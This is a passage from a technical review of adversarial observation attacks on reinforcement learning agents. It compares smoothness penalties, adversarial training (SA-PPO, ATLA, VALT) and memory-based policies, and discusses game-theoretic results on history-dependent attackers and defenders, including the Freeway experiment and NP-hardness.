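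Lambrechts and colleagues' other test is closer to the averaging problem. An agent had to reach a mountain top, observing only its altitude with random noise added. Here too, the networks' hidden states came to contain more information about the belief as the agent improved, although nobody had trained the networks to estimate it. When irrelevant variables were added, the networks gradually stored less information about those variables.

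Ordinary training for reward can teach a recurrent network to combine noisy readings usefully, but it is less clear whether this skill survives an attack. Lambrechts and colleagues measured it mainly on histories from the agent's own policy, and found that the hidden states contained less information about the belief when the agent acted more randomly. An attacker also pushes the agent into unusual histories, so the hidden states may be less informative then too.

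Leeftink and colleagues studied policies trained with PPO, which makes their result more relevant to the robots of Zhang and colleagues. The policies had to stabilise a two-variable model of a nerve cell while observing only its voltage. A linear function of the hidden state reproduced 81% of the variation in the true state for the LSTM and 93% for the GRU. The networks had evidently reconstructed much of what the observations left out, but again from true observations.

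The most worrying evidence comes from *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025), which found that old observations influence the value estimates of agents with memory even in games where only the current frame matters. This could have helped, because an agent that relies a little on each of many observations might be insensitive to a single bad one. To test this, Wang and colleagues added noise to a single frame in recorded runs and measured how the agent's later choices changed.

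One corrupted frame could persist in the agents' hidden state and change their preferred action far into the future. In the simple filter, by contrast, a single error of 0.15 moves h by 0.03, and that shift falls below 0.01 after five more steps. Wang and colleagues saw similar effects in the agents when they shuffled the first few observations of a run without corrupting any, which ruled out the image-processing layers as the cause.

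These agents were not trained with such disturbances, and none of the seven types of memory tested was an LSTM. A policy clearly doesn't learn to average out errors just because it has a memory, but training against an attacker might well teach it to discount a strange observation.

There is no direct evidence that an LSTM policy under attack uses either mechanism. Zhang and colleagues measured the reward their LSTM agents earned but did not examine the hidden states or compare memory lengths. The studies that examined hidden states did not include an attacker.

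A fairly simple experiment could test whether an agent averages out false readings. Researchers could take an LSTM agent trained against an attacker and add errors of equal size to its observations, making them constant, alternating or random. If the agent averages, it should lose far more reward under constant errors than under alternating ones, and this gap should be smaller for a feedforward agent. Testing whether an agent detects false readings would require a network that receives its past actions as inputs. If scrambling those inputs lowers the agent's reward much more under attack than without one, the agent is probably using its past actions to check its observations.

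## The case for smooth networks and adversarial training

An agent does not have to detect a false observation if the observation barely changes its actions. Supporters of smooth networks and adversarial training attribute most of the damage from false observations to networks that react sharply to tiny changes in their input, and to training without attacks. They argue that fixing both would leave little damage for memory to prevent.

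Atari games support this view most clearly. In 2020 Zhang and colleagues attacked agents without recurrent networks by shifting each pixel by at most 1/255 of the brightness range, the smallest step an 8-bit image can store. A standard agent that had won Pong with the maximum score of 21 fell to −21, the minimum. An agent trained with an extra penalty on sharp reactions scored 21 with and without the attack. The researchers also proved that no permitted shift would change this agent's action in any frame it met, so even an attacker with perfect memory could not affect it. In the game BankHeist, the attack cut a standard agent's score from 1,308 to 56, but a smoothed agent's only from 1,235 to 1,232.

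### Two bounds on the damage

The theory behind these results uses the total variation distance between two probability distributions. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any set of actions. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. For a memoryless policy π, let D be the largest such distance that an attacker can cause:

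D = max over s, and over ŝ in B(s), of D_TV( π(· | s), π(· | ŝ) ).

Zhang and colleagues proved that in every state, the worst attack lowers the policy's expected return by at most

2 [ 1 + γ/(1 − γ)² ] · R_max · D,

where R_max is the size of the largest reward. If no permitted report changes the action probabilities much, then no attack can do much harm.

The constant in this bound is very large. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is about 19,800 × D. Returns in this task lie between −100 and 100, so no attack can lower the return by more than 200, and the bound is informative only if D is below about 0.01. For a robot whose single action follows a normal distribution, D reaches that level when a false report moves the mean action by a fortieth of a standard deviation.

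Russo and Proutiere had proved a similar bound in 2019:

2/(1 − γ) · (R_max + γ V_max) · D,

where V_max is the size of the policy's largest expected return without an attack. It is easy to see where the terms come from. At any one step, the changed probabilities lower the expected return by at most 2D times the largest value an action can have, which is R_max + γ V_max. Adding this up over all future steps, with discounting, gives the factor 1/(1 − γ). If V_max is 100, the bound in the example is 20,000 × D, almost the same as before. If the policy's returns never exceed 10 in size, it falls to 2,180 × D.

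Both bounds are loose because they assume that the attacker can cause the largest change at every step, that each change moves probability from the best action to the worst, and that the difference between those two actions is as large as the returns allow. But a walking robot that pushes slightly too hard with one leg can usually correct this at the next step.

The bounds are more useful as a guide to what training should reduce. Russo and Proutiere also gave a version for policies whose action probabilities change by at most L per unit of distance between observations. This bound is proportional to L × ε, so halving L halves the bound. However, it limits only how far an attack can reduce the policy's own return. The random policy in the three-state problem has D = 0 but still earns only half of the possible return.

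Russo and Proutiere's experiments fit the theory, though they don't isolate smoothness. Their attack reduced agents' performance by 30% on a car-driving task with discrete actions and by 13% on a version with continuous actions. The continuous agents used the learning algorithm DDPG, which tends to produce smooth policies, but they also had different actions to choose from.

### How SA-PPO trains a smooth policy

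Zhang and colleagues turned their bound into a training penalty. A PPO policy for a robot usually computes a mean action μ(s) and draws the actual action from a normal distribution around it, with a standard deviation σᵢ for each coordinate i. For each state that the agent visits in training, the penalty is

½ · max over ŝ in B(s) of Σ (μᵢ(ŝ) − μᵢ(s))² / σᵢ²,

where the sum runs over the coordinates of the action. This is the largest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence that an attacker can cause between the two action distributions. KL divergence is easier to compute than total variation distance, and it limits that distance, which is never more than the square root of half the divergence. The agent then trains on the usual PPO objective with κ times the penalty added, where the weight κ determines how much smoothness counts. The combination is called SA-PPO.

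An ordinary gradient search for the worst report inside the box never moves if it starts from the true state, because the penalty is at its minimum of zero when ŝ = s, so its gradient is also zero. Zhang and colleagues tried two solutions. One adds random noise to the gradient steps, which is simple but can miss the worst report. The other, convex relaxation, replaces the network's nonlinear units with simpler bounds and computes an upper limit on the penalty over the whole box. Training the network to lower this limit also restricts the true maximum. The proof for Pong used the same technique.

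The table gives the average reward without an attack, then the reward under the strongest of five attacks. The SA-PPO agents used the noisy gradient search.

| Task | Ordinary PPO | PPO attacked in half of its training steps | SA-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 / 733 | 174 / 42 | 3,523 / 1,403 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 / 914 | −11 / −12 | 4,912 / 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 / 884 | 234 / 98 | 6,624 / 6,074 |

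On Humanoid, a simulated human body with 376 observed numbers, the smooth agent kept 92% of its reward under attack. It also did better than ordinary PPO without an attack. This is probably the best single result for the rival view on robot tasks, although none of the five attacks was learned.

The middle column is evidence against the other half of the view, since training under attack ruined the agents. The attack in these runs chose the observation that the agent itself estimated to have the lowest value, but an observation that looks bad doesn't necessarily make the agent act badly. In 2021 Zhang and colleagues concluded that such attacks had been too weak to make agents robust, and they set out to train agents against a stronger attacker.

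### Learned attacks

A stronger attacker is available because, as in the gridworld, a frozen memoryless policy is simply part of the attacker's environment. The policy turns each report ŝ into action probabilities, which determine the attacker's reward and the chance of each next state:

R̂(s, ŝ) = −Σ π(a | ŝ) R(s, a)

p̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σ π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a)

Both sums run over actions. Nothing on the right depends on the past, so the attacker faces an ordinary MDP, whose optimal solution is the most damaging attack on the policy. Russo and Proutiere derived this MDP in 2019, and it is Lemma 1 in the 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues. By Howard's theorem, the attacker needs only a fixed rule that maps each true state to a report, so memory gives the attacker no advantage against a memoryless agent.

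For a robot, the MDP is too large to solve exactly, so Zhang and colleagues trained the attacker by reinforcement learning:

1. The attacker's network receives the true state s and outputs a change Δ.
2. The program clips s + Δ to the box B(s), which gives the report ŝ.
3. The frozen policy acts on ŝ, and the simulator returns a reward r and the next state.
4. The attacker receives −r.
5. After a batch of such steps, PPO updates the attacker's network, and the procedure starts again.

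The attacker must be able to run the agent but does not need to see its weights. Training the attacker may not find the worst attack, so the policy's reward under a learned attack is only an upper bound on its worst-case value.

Most earlier attacks looked for a false observation that would do immediate harm, such as by changing the current action as much as possible. A learned attacker can also do less damage now to cause a fall later. On Ant, the strongest earlier attack left an ordinary PPO agent with a reward of 268, while the learned attack made the robot run backwards and reduced the reward to −872. On HalfCheetah, the reward was 489 under the strongest earlier attack and −660 under the learned one. Russo and Proutiere's attacker for Pong could move the ball or one of the bars by a single pixel, and after 500 training episodes it kept the agent near the lowest possible score.

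SA-PPO agents resisted learned attacks much better, with rewards of 2,511 on Ant and 3,028 on HalfCheetah. But smoothness roughly halved the reward on HalfCheetah when there was no attack, from 7,117 for the ordinary agent to 3,632 for the SA-PPO agent.

### Training the agent and the attacker in turns

Alternating training with learned adversaries, or ATLA, puts the learned attacker inside the agent's training. Zhang and colleagues start with an untrained agent and an untrained attacker, and repeat two steps:

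1. They hold the attacker fixed, let the agent act on its false reports for a batch of runs, and update the agent with PPO to raise its reward.
2. They hold the agent fixed, collect another batch, and update the attacker with PPO to lower that reward.

The attacker therefore adapts as the agent improves, whereas the earlier attacks followed a fixed procedure. The agent has to learn from the false observations. When Zhang and colleagues trained the agent's policy and value estimate on the true states instead, the results were worse.

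Adversarial training can correct mistakes that smoothness does not address. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo et al., 2025) describes an agent that must cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wider one. The narrow bridge is the better choice in clear weather, but the wide one is safer in thick fog. A smoothness penalty gives the agent no reason to change its route, but training under attack does, because the agent keeps falling off the narrow bridge.

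The agent needs no memory to prefer the wide bridge. This is a serious objection to the case for memory, because choosing the narrow bridge is a fault in the policy, not the network. Some of what Zhang and colleagues call intrinsic weakness can therefore be fixed without memory, at least where a safer route exists.

In the 2021 experiments, ATLA helped feedforward agents. It raised their best-attack reward, the lowest average reward under any of the attacks tried, from −660 to 2,170 on HalfCheetah and from 1,086 to 2,213 on Walker2d. But smoothness was clearly the stronger memoryless defence. Feedforward SA-PPO agents did better than feedforward ATLA agents on all four tasks, though this contradicts the paper's text on Hopper and Walker2d. The gap was widest on Ant, where SA-PPO agents scored 2,511 and ATLA agents scored 33. The highest rewards under attack came from agents that combined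 smoothness, ATLA and an LSTM.

### The limit of smoothness on Hopper

Zhang and colleagues tested whether more smoothness would make a fragile agent robust enough by training SA-PPO agents on Hopper with larger and larger values of the weight κ. Under the strongest attack, none of them matched the ATLA agent. Without any attack, the agent trained at κ = 1.0 earned a reward of only 1,436, while the SA-PPO agent in their main comparison earned 3,705.

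This is plausibly because Hopper balances on one leg and has to correct small tilts firmly. The penalty discourages firm responses to small changes in the observation, whether the tilt is real or the attacker invented it, so with a large enough κ the robot can no longer balance properly. Nie, Ji and colleagues (2024) warn more generally, in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, that such penalties can restrict what a network can express, especially when the attacker is allowed large changes.

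The Hopper result is weak evidence for memory, however. The feedforward ATLA agent scored only 976 under attack, below SA-PPO's 1,076 in the main comparison, so the agent that SA-PPO could not match at any value of κ presumably had an LSTM. Unlike the SA-PPO agents, it had a memory and was trained against a learned attacker, and either could explain the difference.

### Smoothness built into the network

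Nie and colleagues avoid the penalty by using a network whose outputs cannot change sharply. Each unit sorts the absolute values of its inputs and adds them up with fixed weights that total less than 1, so if the attacker changes every observed number by at most ε, no action's score changes by more than ε. The agent takes the action with the highest score, and the attacker cannot change that choice if its score leads the second-best by more than 2ε. With scores of 0.9 and 0.6, for example, the choice is safe for any ε below 0.15.

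This guarantee doesn't involve the enormous constant in the earlier bounds. But the scores change continuously with the observation, so two actions tie at the boundary where the agent switches between them. Near that boundary, the guarantee covers only very small changes to the observation. An agent that often passes through such regions, or stays in them, may still be easy to attack. The method, SortRL, applies to tasks with discrete actions, and its policies have no memory.

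### Adversarial training without a separate attacker

ATLA needs about twice as much experience as ordinary training, because the agent and the attacker each learn from their own runs. Nakanishi and colleagues found a way to do without the attacker's runs. Their agent learns an action value Q(s, a), which is the expected return from taking action a in the true state s and facing the attacker from then on. If the attacker reports ŝ, the agent chooses its action as if ŝ were true, and its expected return is

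V(s, ŝ) = Σ π(a | ŝ) Q(s, a).

The attacker's expected return is the same number with the sign reversed. Nakanishi and colleagues call this symmetric policy evaluation. Because one set of estimates applies to both sides, a program can search the box for the report with the lowest V(s, ŝ) instead of training an attacker by trial and error.

They use this in two versions of the VALT method. In VALT-EPS, the imagined attacker sends the worst report with a fixed probability and a random one otherwise. In VALT-SOFT, it chooses among all permitted reports with probabilities proportional to exp(−V(s, ŝ)/τ), which favours damaging reports, and more strongly when τ is smaller. Nakanishi and colleagues suspect that these softened attackers make training more stable than a contest between two agents that each try to exploit the other fully.

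VALT is also off-policy, which means the agent can learn from stored experience that older versions of its policy collected. It builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard off-policy algorithm. VALT needed 1 million simulator steps on HalfCheetah and 3 million on Ant, while ATLA needed 10 million and 20 million.

The SAC agents were feedforward networks with two hidden layers of 256 units. For comparison, Nakanishi and colleagues trained PPO agents with several defences, using LSTMs where the original code supported them. The table gives the lowest average reward under any of their attacks, including learned ones.

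| Task | SAC, no defence, no memory | Best defended SAC, no memory | Best defended PPO with an LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −51 | 4,647 | 3,504 |
| Hopper | 2,979 | 3,212 | 1,806 |
| Walker2d | 337 | 5,180 | 2,359 |
| Ant | −1,953 | 2,757 | 3,196 |

The memoryless agents did better on three of the four tasks. The exception was Ant, where a PPO agent with an LSTM and a smoothness penalty did best. On Hopper, even the SAC agent without any defence easily beat every PPO agent with an LSTM. Among the SAC agents, VALT gave the best result on every task except Walker2d, where SAC with only a smoothness penalty did better.

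These figures count against the view that robustness requires memory. They don't measure the effect of memory, though, because the two groups of agents also used different learning algorithms. Nakanishi and colleagues even suggest that the LSTM is probably why their PPO agents with a smoothness penalty did better than earlier papers had reported. To isolate the effect of memory, they would need a SAC agent with an LSTM and the same defences, which their comparison lacks.

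### Attacks that leave the task solvable

Adversarial training was still among the most widely studied defences in 2026, according to *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026), which describes regularisation as another established family. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a library and benchmark for such defences, reports that adversarial training takes a lot of computation and has limited success against attacks that the agent did not meet in training. It also finds that no defence works everywhere.

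Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the trouble lies partly in using one attack strength everywhere. If the only route to the goal crosses a narrow bridge, an attacker who corrupts the observation completely on that bridge makes the task impossible, and the agent learns nothing from failing at it. In open terrain, the same attack might be a useful exercise. They therefore limit the attack in each situation so that a policy adapted to it could still earn at least

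Q_worst + α (Q_clean − Q_worst),

where Q_clean is the best achievable return without an attack, Q_worst is the best achievable return under the strongest attack, and α is a number between 0 and 1. If these returns are 100 and 20 and α is 0.6, the attack must leave a return of 68 within reach.

Nobody knows these optimal returns for a robot, so Schott and colleagues train a network to predict the reward a slowly updated copy of the agent would get after an attack of a given strength. The program tries 40 strengths, finds the largest one at which the predicted reward is still high enough, and draws the actual strength at random from a distribution scaled by that value.

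They tested the method on HalfCheetah with SAC agents that chose their actions from the current observation alone. Agents trained against a single attack strength did well at that strength but worse at much weaker or stronger ones. Training with random strengths produced broader robustness. The new method with α = 0.6 did better still at every strength tested, and also without an attack. The result is promising, but it covers only one task, with three training runs per setting.

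The strength of attack this rule allows depends on whether the agent has a memory. In the earlier two-state example, the constant report severely reduces the reward of memoryless agents but only slightly reduces that of an agent that remembers its last action. A program that estimates how much reward a memoryless agent could still get might reject this attack as too destructive, although an agent with memory could learn to defeat it.

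## The objection that attackers can use history too

A belief about a fixed attacker is correct only while the attacker keeps to the same rule. An attacker who knows that the agent remembers can plan a sequence of reports, choosing each one to fit what the agent has already recorded. How much the agent gains from memory then depends on how well the attacker can respond to it. Theory is more useful than experiments here, because researchers can solve small games between the agent and the attacker exactly.

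### No memoryless policy is best from every start

By Howard's theorem, an ordinary MDP has a policy that is best from every starting state. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that an SA-MDP may have no such memoryless policy. Their counterexample is the three-state problem from earlier, where acting at random beats the policy optimal under true observations. The agent can stay or move, and moving takes it from state 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 back to 1. It earns 1 for moving out of state 1, 1 for each step it stays in state 2 or 3, and nothing otherwise. The attacker may report any of the three states at any time. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 100.

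An agent that always stays secures 100 if it starts in state 2 or 3, but nothing if it starts in state 1. An agent that flips a coin at every step secures 50 from any state. A policy that is best from every starting state would have to secure at least 50 from state 1 and 100 from the other two. But an agent in state 2 or 3 earns 100 only if it stays at every step. If any report made it move, even occasionally, the attacker would send that report. So the agent must stay whatever the report, which means it earns nothing if it starts in state 1.

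The same example also shows that deterministic policies, which are good enough in MDPs, may not be in SA-MDPs. Six of the eight deterministic memoryless policies stay on some reports and move on others, so the attacker can always trigger the wrong action and reduce the return to zero. The seventh always moves and gets a return of about 33. The eighth always stays and has a lower return than the coin flip from state 1. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the usual definition of an optimal policy probably doesn't suit SA-MDPs, and suggested that later work could change the definition or use history-dependent policies.

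### Forging a history

A policy with memory has an obvious way to try to escape the conflict. It could stay at first, and start moving once its record suggests that it is stuck in state 1. Kaplowitz and colleagues proved in 2026 that no such policy can be best from every start, using the same three states. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose a history-dependent policy is best from every start. It must then earn something from state 1, even if the attacker reports truthfully.
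2. As long as the agent stays in state 1, a truthful attacker reports "1" every time. At some step n the agent must move with positive probability for the first time, or it would never earn anything.
3. Now let the agent start in state 3, and let the attacker report "1" every time. The agent's record is the same as before, so it stays until step n and then moves with the same probability.
4. Moving out of state 3 earns nothing, while staying would have earned 1. The policy therefore secures less than 100 from state 3, although an agent that always stays secures the full 100.

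The attacker has forged the exact history that makes the agent change its behaviour. The agent's own actions are genuine, but they don't expose the forgery, because staying leaves the agent where it is in both states.

A forgery works only if the attacker is allowed to send every report in it. Here the attacker can report anything, so it is much stronger than one that can only shift a robot's joint readings by a few hundredths. In the corridor with a one-cell limit, an attacker cannot convince an agent in cell 6 that it is in cell 9. The attacker can keep up a forgery only while the agent's candidate states include a wrong one that calls for a different action. The theorem proves that some SA-MDPs allow this indefinitely, but does not establish how common they are.

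### What it is worth to know the start

Although no policy is best from every start, memory can still help a great deal when the agent knows where it begins. The rules of the three-state problem give these guaranteed values:

| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Flip a coin at every step | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Move once, then always stay | 100 | 99 | 0 |

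The last policy needs memory to distinguish the first step from later ones. It ignores all reports, so the attacker cannot influence it. From state 1 it guarantees the largest possible return, while the best memoryless policy guarantees only about 61. An attacker can limit a memoryless agent to that return by sending the same report at every step, so that the agent always moves with the same probability. The best such probability is about 0.1.

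If the agent is equally likely to start in any of the three states, memory adds nothing. An attacker who always reports "1" gives no information, and an agent without information can't average more than 2/3 of a reward per step. Always staying, which needs no memory, achieves that average, for a total of about 67. In this example, then, memory helps by preserving what the agent knew at the outset.

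Kaplowitz and colleagues also proved that a best history-dependent policy always exists once the starting distribution is given. To prove this, they treated the attack as a zero-sum game and looked for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither side can gain by changing only its own policy. The agent policies that appear in some equilibrium are exactly those with the highest guaranteed value.

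For a run of fixed length, each side has a finite number of plans that cover every contingency. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees each side a best way to choose among its plans at random. A theorem by Harold Kuhn converts this single random choice into a policy that randomises step by step, but only if both sides remember everything they have seen and done. To cover endless runs, the proof takes the limit of longer and longer games. This works because the rewards after the first N steps are together worth at most γᴺ R_max/(1 − γ), which shrinks towards zero as N grows.

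When both sides remember everything, the agent can also expect the same return no matter who has to reveal a policy first. This can fail without memory, which affects how to interpret the best-known example of an attacker who uses history.

### Computing an equilibrium

To compute these policies, Kaplowitz and colleagues converted the SA-MDP into a type of game for which Karel Horák and colleagues had already built a solver. It is a one-sided partially observable stochastic game, in which one player sees everything, the other sees only observations, and both act at the same moment. In an SA-MDP the attacker acts first and the agent responds, so the conversion splits each step into two half-steps:

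1. The attacker chooses a report from B(s), while the agent has only a dummy action available.
2. The agent chooses its real action, while the attacker has only a dummy action. The world then moves to its next state.

Each half-step has a discount factor of √γ, and the converted game divides the reward by √γ to compensate. The reward of step t arrives in half-step 2t + 1, so it counts for

(√γ)²ᵗ⁺¹ · R/√γ = γᵗ R,

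exactly as in the original problem. Every policy in one game corresponds to one policy in the other, with the same expected return.

The solver uses heuristic search value iteration, which keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value of the game at each belief it has reached. It repeatedly explores the line of play where the gap between the bounds matters most, and stops when the gap at the starting belief is at most a chosen ε. The two resulting policies form an ε-equilibrium, meaning neither side could gain more than ε by switching policies.

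An agent cannot compute its belief without knowing the attacker's rule. In its half of the solution, the agent instead carries a list with one number for each possible state. Each number is a return that the rest of its plan guarantees if that state is the true one. After every action and report, the agent moves to the next list in the plan. It can do this without probabilities or any knowledge of what the attacker is doing, so in principle a memory can be useful under attack without containing a belief.

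Longer runs require far more computation, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. On randomly generated problems with four actions, the mean solving time rose from 0.08 seconds for four steps to 1.5 seconds for six and 52 seconds for eight. A problem with ten steps had 3.1 million states and took 2,200 seconds and 8.6 gigabytes of memory. For larger problems, Kaplowitz and colleagues suggest neural networks trained by self-play or searches of limited depth, though these would lose the guarantee.

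### A game with two stages

Kaplowitz and colleagues built a game small enough to solve by hand. The agent starts in a known state and chooses A or B. (A third option, C, costs so much that no sensible agent takes it.) After A, the agent is equally likely to be in state 2 or state 3. After B, it is equally likely to be in state 1 or state 2. The attacker then sends one report, the agent chooses A, B or C again, and the game ends with one of these payoffs:

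| True state | Permitted reports | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "1" or "2" | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | "2" or "3" | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| 3 | "3" or "1" | −2 | −2 | 0 |

An attacker who has seen the agent's first action can make the report useless. After A, the attacker always reports "3", which it is allowed to do in states 2 and 3. After B, it always reports "2", which it is allowed to do in states 1 and 2. The agent learns nothing from either report, and its best reply is B, which earns 2 or −2 with equal probability, averaging 0. The agent can also guarantee an average of 0 against any attacker by playing A first and then B regardless of the report. The value of the game is therefore 0 when both sides use history.

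In state 2, the attacker's best report is "3" if the agent got there by playing A and "2" if it played B, but a memoryless attacker can't tell which happened. Its best rule is to send each report half the time in state 2, and always report "2" in state 1 and "3" in state 3.

Against this rule the agent can earn 0.25. If it plays A first, it then reads "2" a quarter of the time. After A, that reading can only come from state 2, so the agent plays B and earns 2. Otherwise it reads "3". In that case state 3 is twice as likely as state 2, and the agent's best reply is C, which earns −1/3 on average. The total is ¼ · 2 − ¾ · ⅓ = 0.25. Playing B first also earns 0.25.

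Kaplowitz and colleagues give a value of 0.25 when both sides are memoryless and 0 when both use history. They conclude that the agent is strictly worse off against an attacker with history, even if the agent has history too. The payoffs don't support the claim that an agent would do better if neither side had memory, though a quick reading of this conclusion suggests it.

### Who commits first

Kaplowitz and colleagues calculated the 0.25 by assuming that the attacker commits first and the agent chooses its policy knowing the attacker's rule. They worked out the agent's best response to each memoryless reporting rule, then found the rule that makes this response worth least. A guaranteed value assumes the opposite order, with the attacker responding to the agent's policy. The second order is usually the relevant one for a deployed robot, since an attacker can study the finished policy.

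With the agent committing first, the payoffs imply that a memoryless agent cannot secure more than 0, even against a memoryless attacker. Consider the probabilities with which the agent plays B after reading "2" and after reading "3", and let b be the lower of the two. The attacker can respond as follows:

- In state 2 it sends whichever report makes B less likely, so the agent earns 3b − 1 on average.
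- In state 3 it reports "3". The agent plays B with probability b or more, and so earns at most −2b.
- In state 1 it reports "2", and again the agent earns at most −2b.

Whichever first action the agent takes, it ends up in state 2 half the time and in another state half the time. Its average is therefore at most (3b − 1 − 2b)/2 = (b − 1)/2, which is never above 0. The policy "A, then always B" has b = 1 and reaches 0.

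Kaplowitz and colleagues list a memoryless policy for the agent that plays A first and then answers reports of "1", "2" and "3" with A, B and C. This policy earns 0.25 against the attacker policy they list beside it. But if the attacker switches to reporting "3" in state 2 and "1" in state 3, the agent earns −1 or −2 with equal probability, an average of −1.5. They call the two policies an equilibrium, but the attacker would gain by changing its policy. No pair of memoryless policies is an equilibrium in this game. If one were, the order of commitment would not matter, but the two orders give 0 and 0.25.

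An agent with memory can secure 0.25 against every memoryless attacker. It tosses a coin at the start and follows one of two plans:

| First action | Reply to "1" | Reply to "2" | Reply to "3" | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | B | C | (3q − 1)/2 |
| B | A | A | B | (2 − 3q)/2 |

The attacker's rule affects the payoffs only through q, the probability that the attacker reports state 2 truthfully. Raising q increases the first plan's payoff and lowers the second's by the same amount. Their average is 0.25 for every q, so the attacker cannot lower it. The agent can't guarantee more than 0.25 either, because the attacker's best memoryless rule holds every agent to that payoff.

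The mixture isn't a memoryless policy, even though each plan is one by itself. The agent must answer "2" with B if it began with A, and with A if it began with B, so it has to remember its first action. Kuhn's theorem fails here because an agent that can't remember which plan it chose can't reproduce the mixture by randomising step by step.

The mixture is a bad choice against an attacker who remembers the agent's actions. Once the attacker has seen the first action, it knows which plan the agent is following. It reports state 2 as "3" after A and as "2" after B, and the agent averages −0.5, whereas "A, then always B" would still have earned 0. A policy that uses memory to exploit forgetful attackers can therefore do worse against a better-informed attacker than a policy with no memory. The agent does worse here because the attacker sees its action. An attacker who remembered only past states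 would not know how the agent had reached state 2, and the mixture would still secure 0.25.

The guaranteed values for the four combinations are:

| | Attacker without memory | Attacker with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without memory | 0 | 0 |
| Agent with memory | 0.25 | 0 |

Part of this pattern holds in every SA-MDP with a given starting distribution. Write G(X, Y) for the best value that an agent of type X can guarantee against attackers of type Y, where M means memoryless and H means with history. Then

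G(M, M) = G(M, H) ≤ G(H, H) ≤ G(H, M).

The equality holds because, as before, an attacker gains nothing from memory against a fixed, memoryless policy, though in a run of fixed length the attacker may also need to know how many steps are left. The first inequality follows from the subset argument for agents, and the second holds because memoryless attackers are a subset of all attackers.

Giving memory to both sides therefore never lowers what the best policy can guarantee, although the attacker's memory can cancel everything the agent gained from its own, as in the two-stage game. This weakens the objection considerably, but only for an agent that plays the best policy. A badly chosen policy with memory has no such protection, as the mixture that averaged −0.5 shows.

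### A few seconds of Freeway

The two-stage game doesn't show whether memory ever helps when the attacker has it too. It does help in the three-state problem, where moving once and then staying guarantees 100 from state 1 against any attacker. Kaplowitz and colleagues found a less artificial example in Freeway, an Atari game in which the player guides a chicken across a busy road.

The agent made 12 decisions, each lasting 30 frames, for a total of about six seconds of play. A program listed every state the game could reach in that time and merged those that behaved identically. With the game's default settings, the attack was pointless because the game always started the same way, and an agent could follow an optimal fixed sequence of moves without looking at the screen.

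The researchers therefore made the start uncertain. They let the game run for random lengths of time until they had found two states with similar screens, and started the agent in either one with equal probability. The attacker could alter the image by a total distance of up to 500, or about 2.7 of the 256 grey levels per pixel if it spread the change evenly. The two starting screens were 487 apart, so the attacker could pass one off as the other. The solver needed about two seconds and gave these values:

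| Situation | Value for the agent |
|---|---|
| No attacker | 0.857 |
| Attack, both sides with history | 0.817 |
| Attack, both sides memoryless | 0.759 |

The attack lowers the agent's value by 0.098 when neither side has memory and by 0.040, about 59% less, when both do. Kaplowitz and colleagues attribute the difference to the agent using its history to detect manipulation. The value with history is accurate to within 0.0003, but they describe the memoryless value as approximate, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

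The researchers chose the two starting states because an attacker could make them hard to tell apart. The result covers only that pair of states in one game, and it describes the best possible policies, not trained networks. Still, it is the clearest evidence so far that memory can help against an attacker who also remembers and responds as well as possible.

Kaplowitz and colleagues comment that in theory history could help or hurt the agent, which fits their two results, a fall from 0.25 to 0 in the two-stage game and a rise from 0.759 to 0.817 in the other. But the fall depends on letting the attacker commit first in the memoryless case. The agent's guaranteed value in the two-stage game is 0 with or without memory, so by that measure giving both sides memory changes nothing there, while it helps the agent in the other game.

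The difference is probably due to the number of reports. In the two-stage game, the agent receives only one report that could be false, and it has no earlier evidence to check that report against. The agent remembers its first action, but the attacker also knows that action and can choose a report that reveals nothing more. In Freeway, the agent sees 12 screens in a row. To keep both starting states plausible, the attacker has to find a permitted image that fits both versions of the run at every decision. If the attacker fails once, an agent with memory can remember what it learned, while a memoryless agent forgets it at the next decision.

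Kaplowitz and colleagues also sketch how an attacker might adapt to an agent with memory. Suppose the attacker can't misreport a certain state, and that state always leads to the same next one. An agent that remembers the first state then knows it is in the second, so a false report there is wasted. They expect the attacker to concentrate on other states, where a false report can still leave the agent unsure of its position, so memory may lead to more attacks on those states.

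### How hard it is to find the best defence

There are reasons to think the problem itself is hard, and that exponential running time is not just a weakness of one algorithm. In *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023) study attackers who may alter states, observations, actions or rewards. They define the best defence as the policy with the highest return when the attacker responds to it as well as possible. They note that an agent under observation attack cannot see the true state, so its best defence generally depends on history, as does the attacker's best response.

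Finding even an approximately best defence is NP-hard when the attacker can alter observations. The proof starts with any POMDP in which each state s produces one fixed observation o(s), and allows the attacker to report only o(s) in that state. The attacker then has no choices to make, so the best defence is the best policy for the POMDP. A fast method for finding defences would therefore also solve these POMDPs quickly, but POMDPs are known to be NP-hard to solve even approximately. The same argument covers other POMDPs, since adding a modest number of states can make their observations deterministic.

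McMahan and colleagues note that the problem stays NP-hard when both sides are memoryless, as Littman's result on POMDPs would suggest. In *Bounded-Memory Strategies in Partial-Information Games*, Bose, Ibsen-Jensen and Totzke prove that approximating the value of a zero-sum game with partial information is also NP-hard when the players have a fixed memory limit and care about their long-run average reward.

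The hardness comes specifically from false observations. McMahan and colleagues show that if the agent sees the true state and the attacker can alter only states, actions or rewards, the best defence against a purely hostile attacker can be computed in polynomial time, provided the number of possible rewards is finite. The agent also doesn't need memory in that case, because one fixed rule from states to actions is enough.

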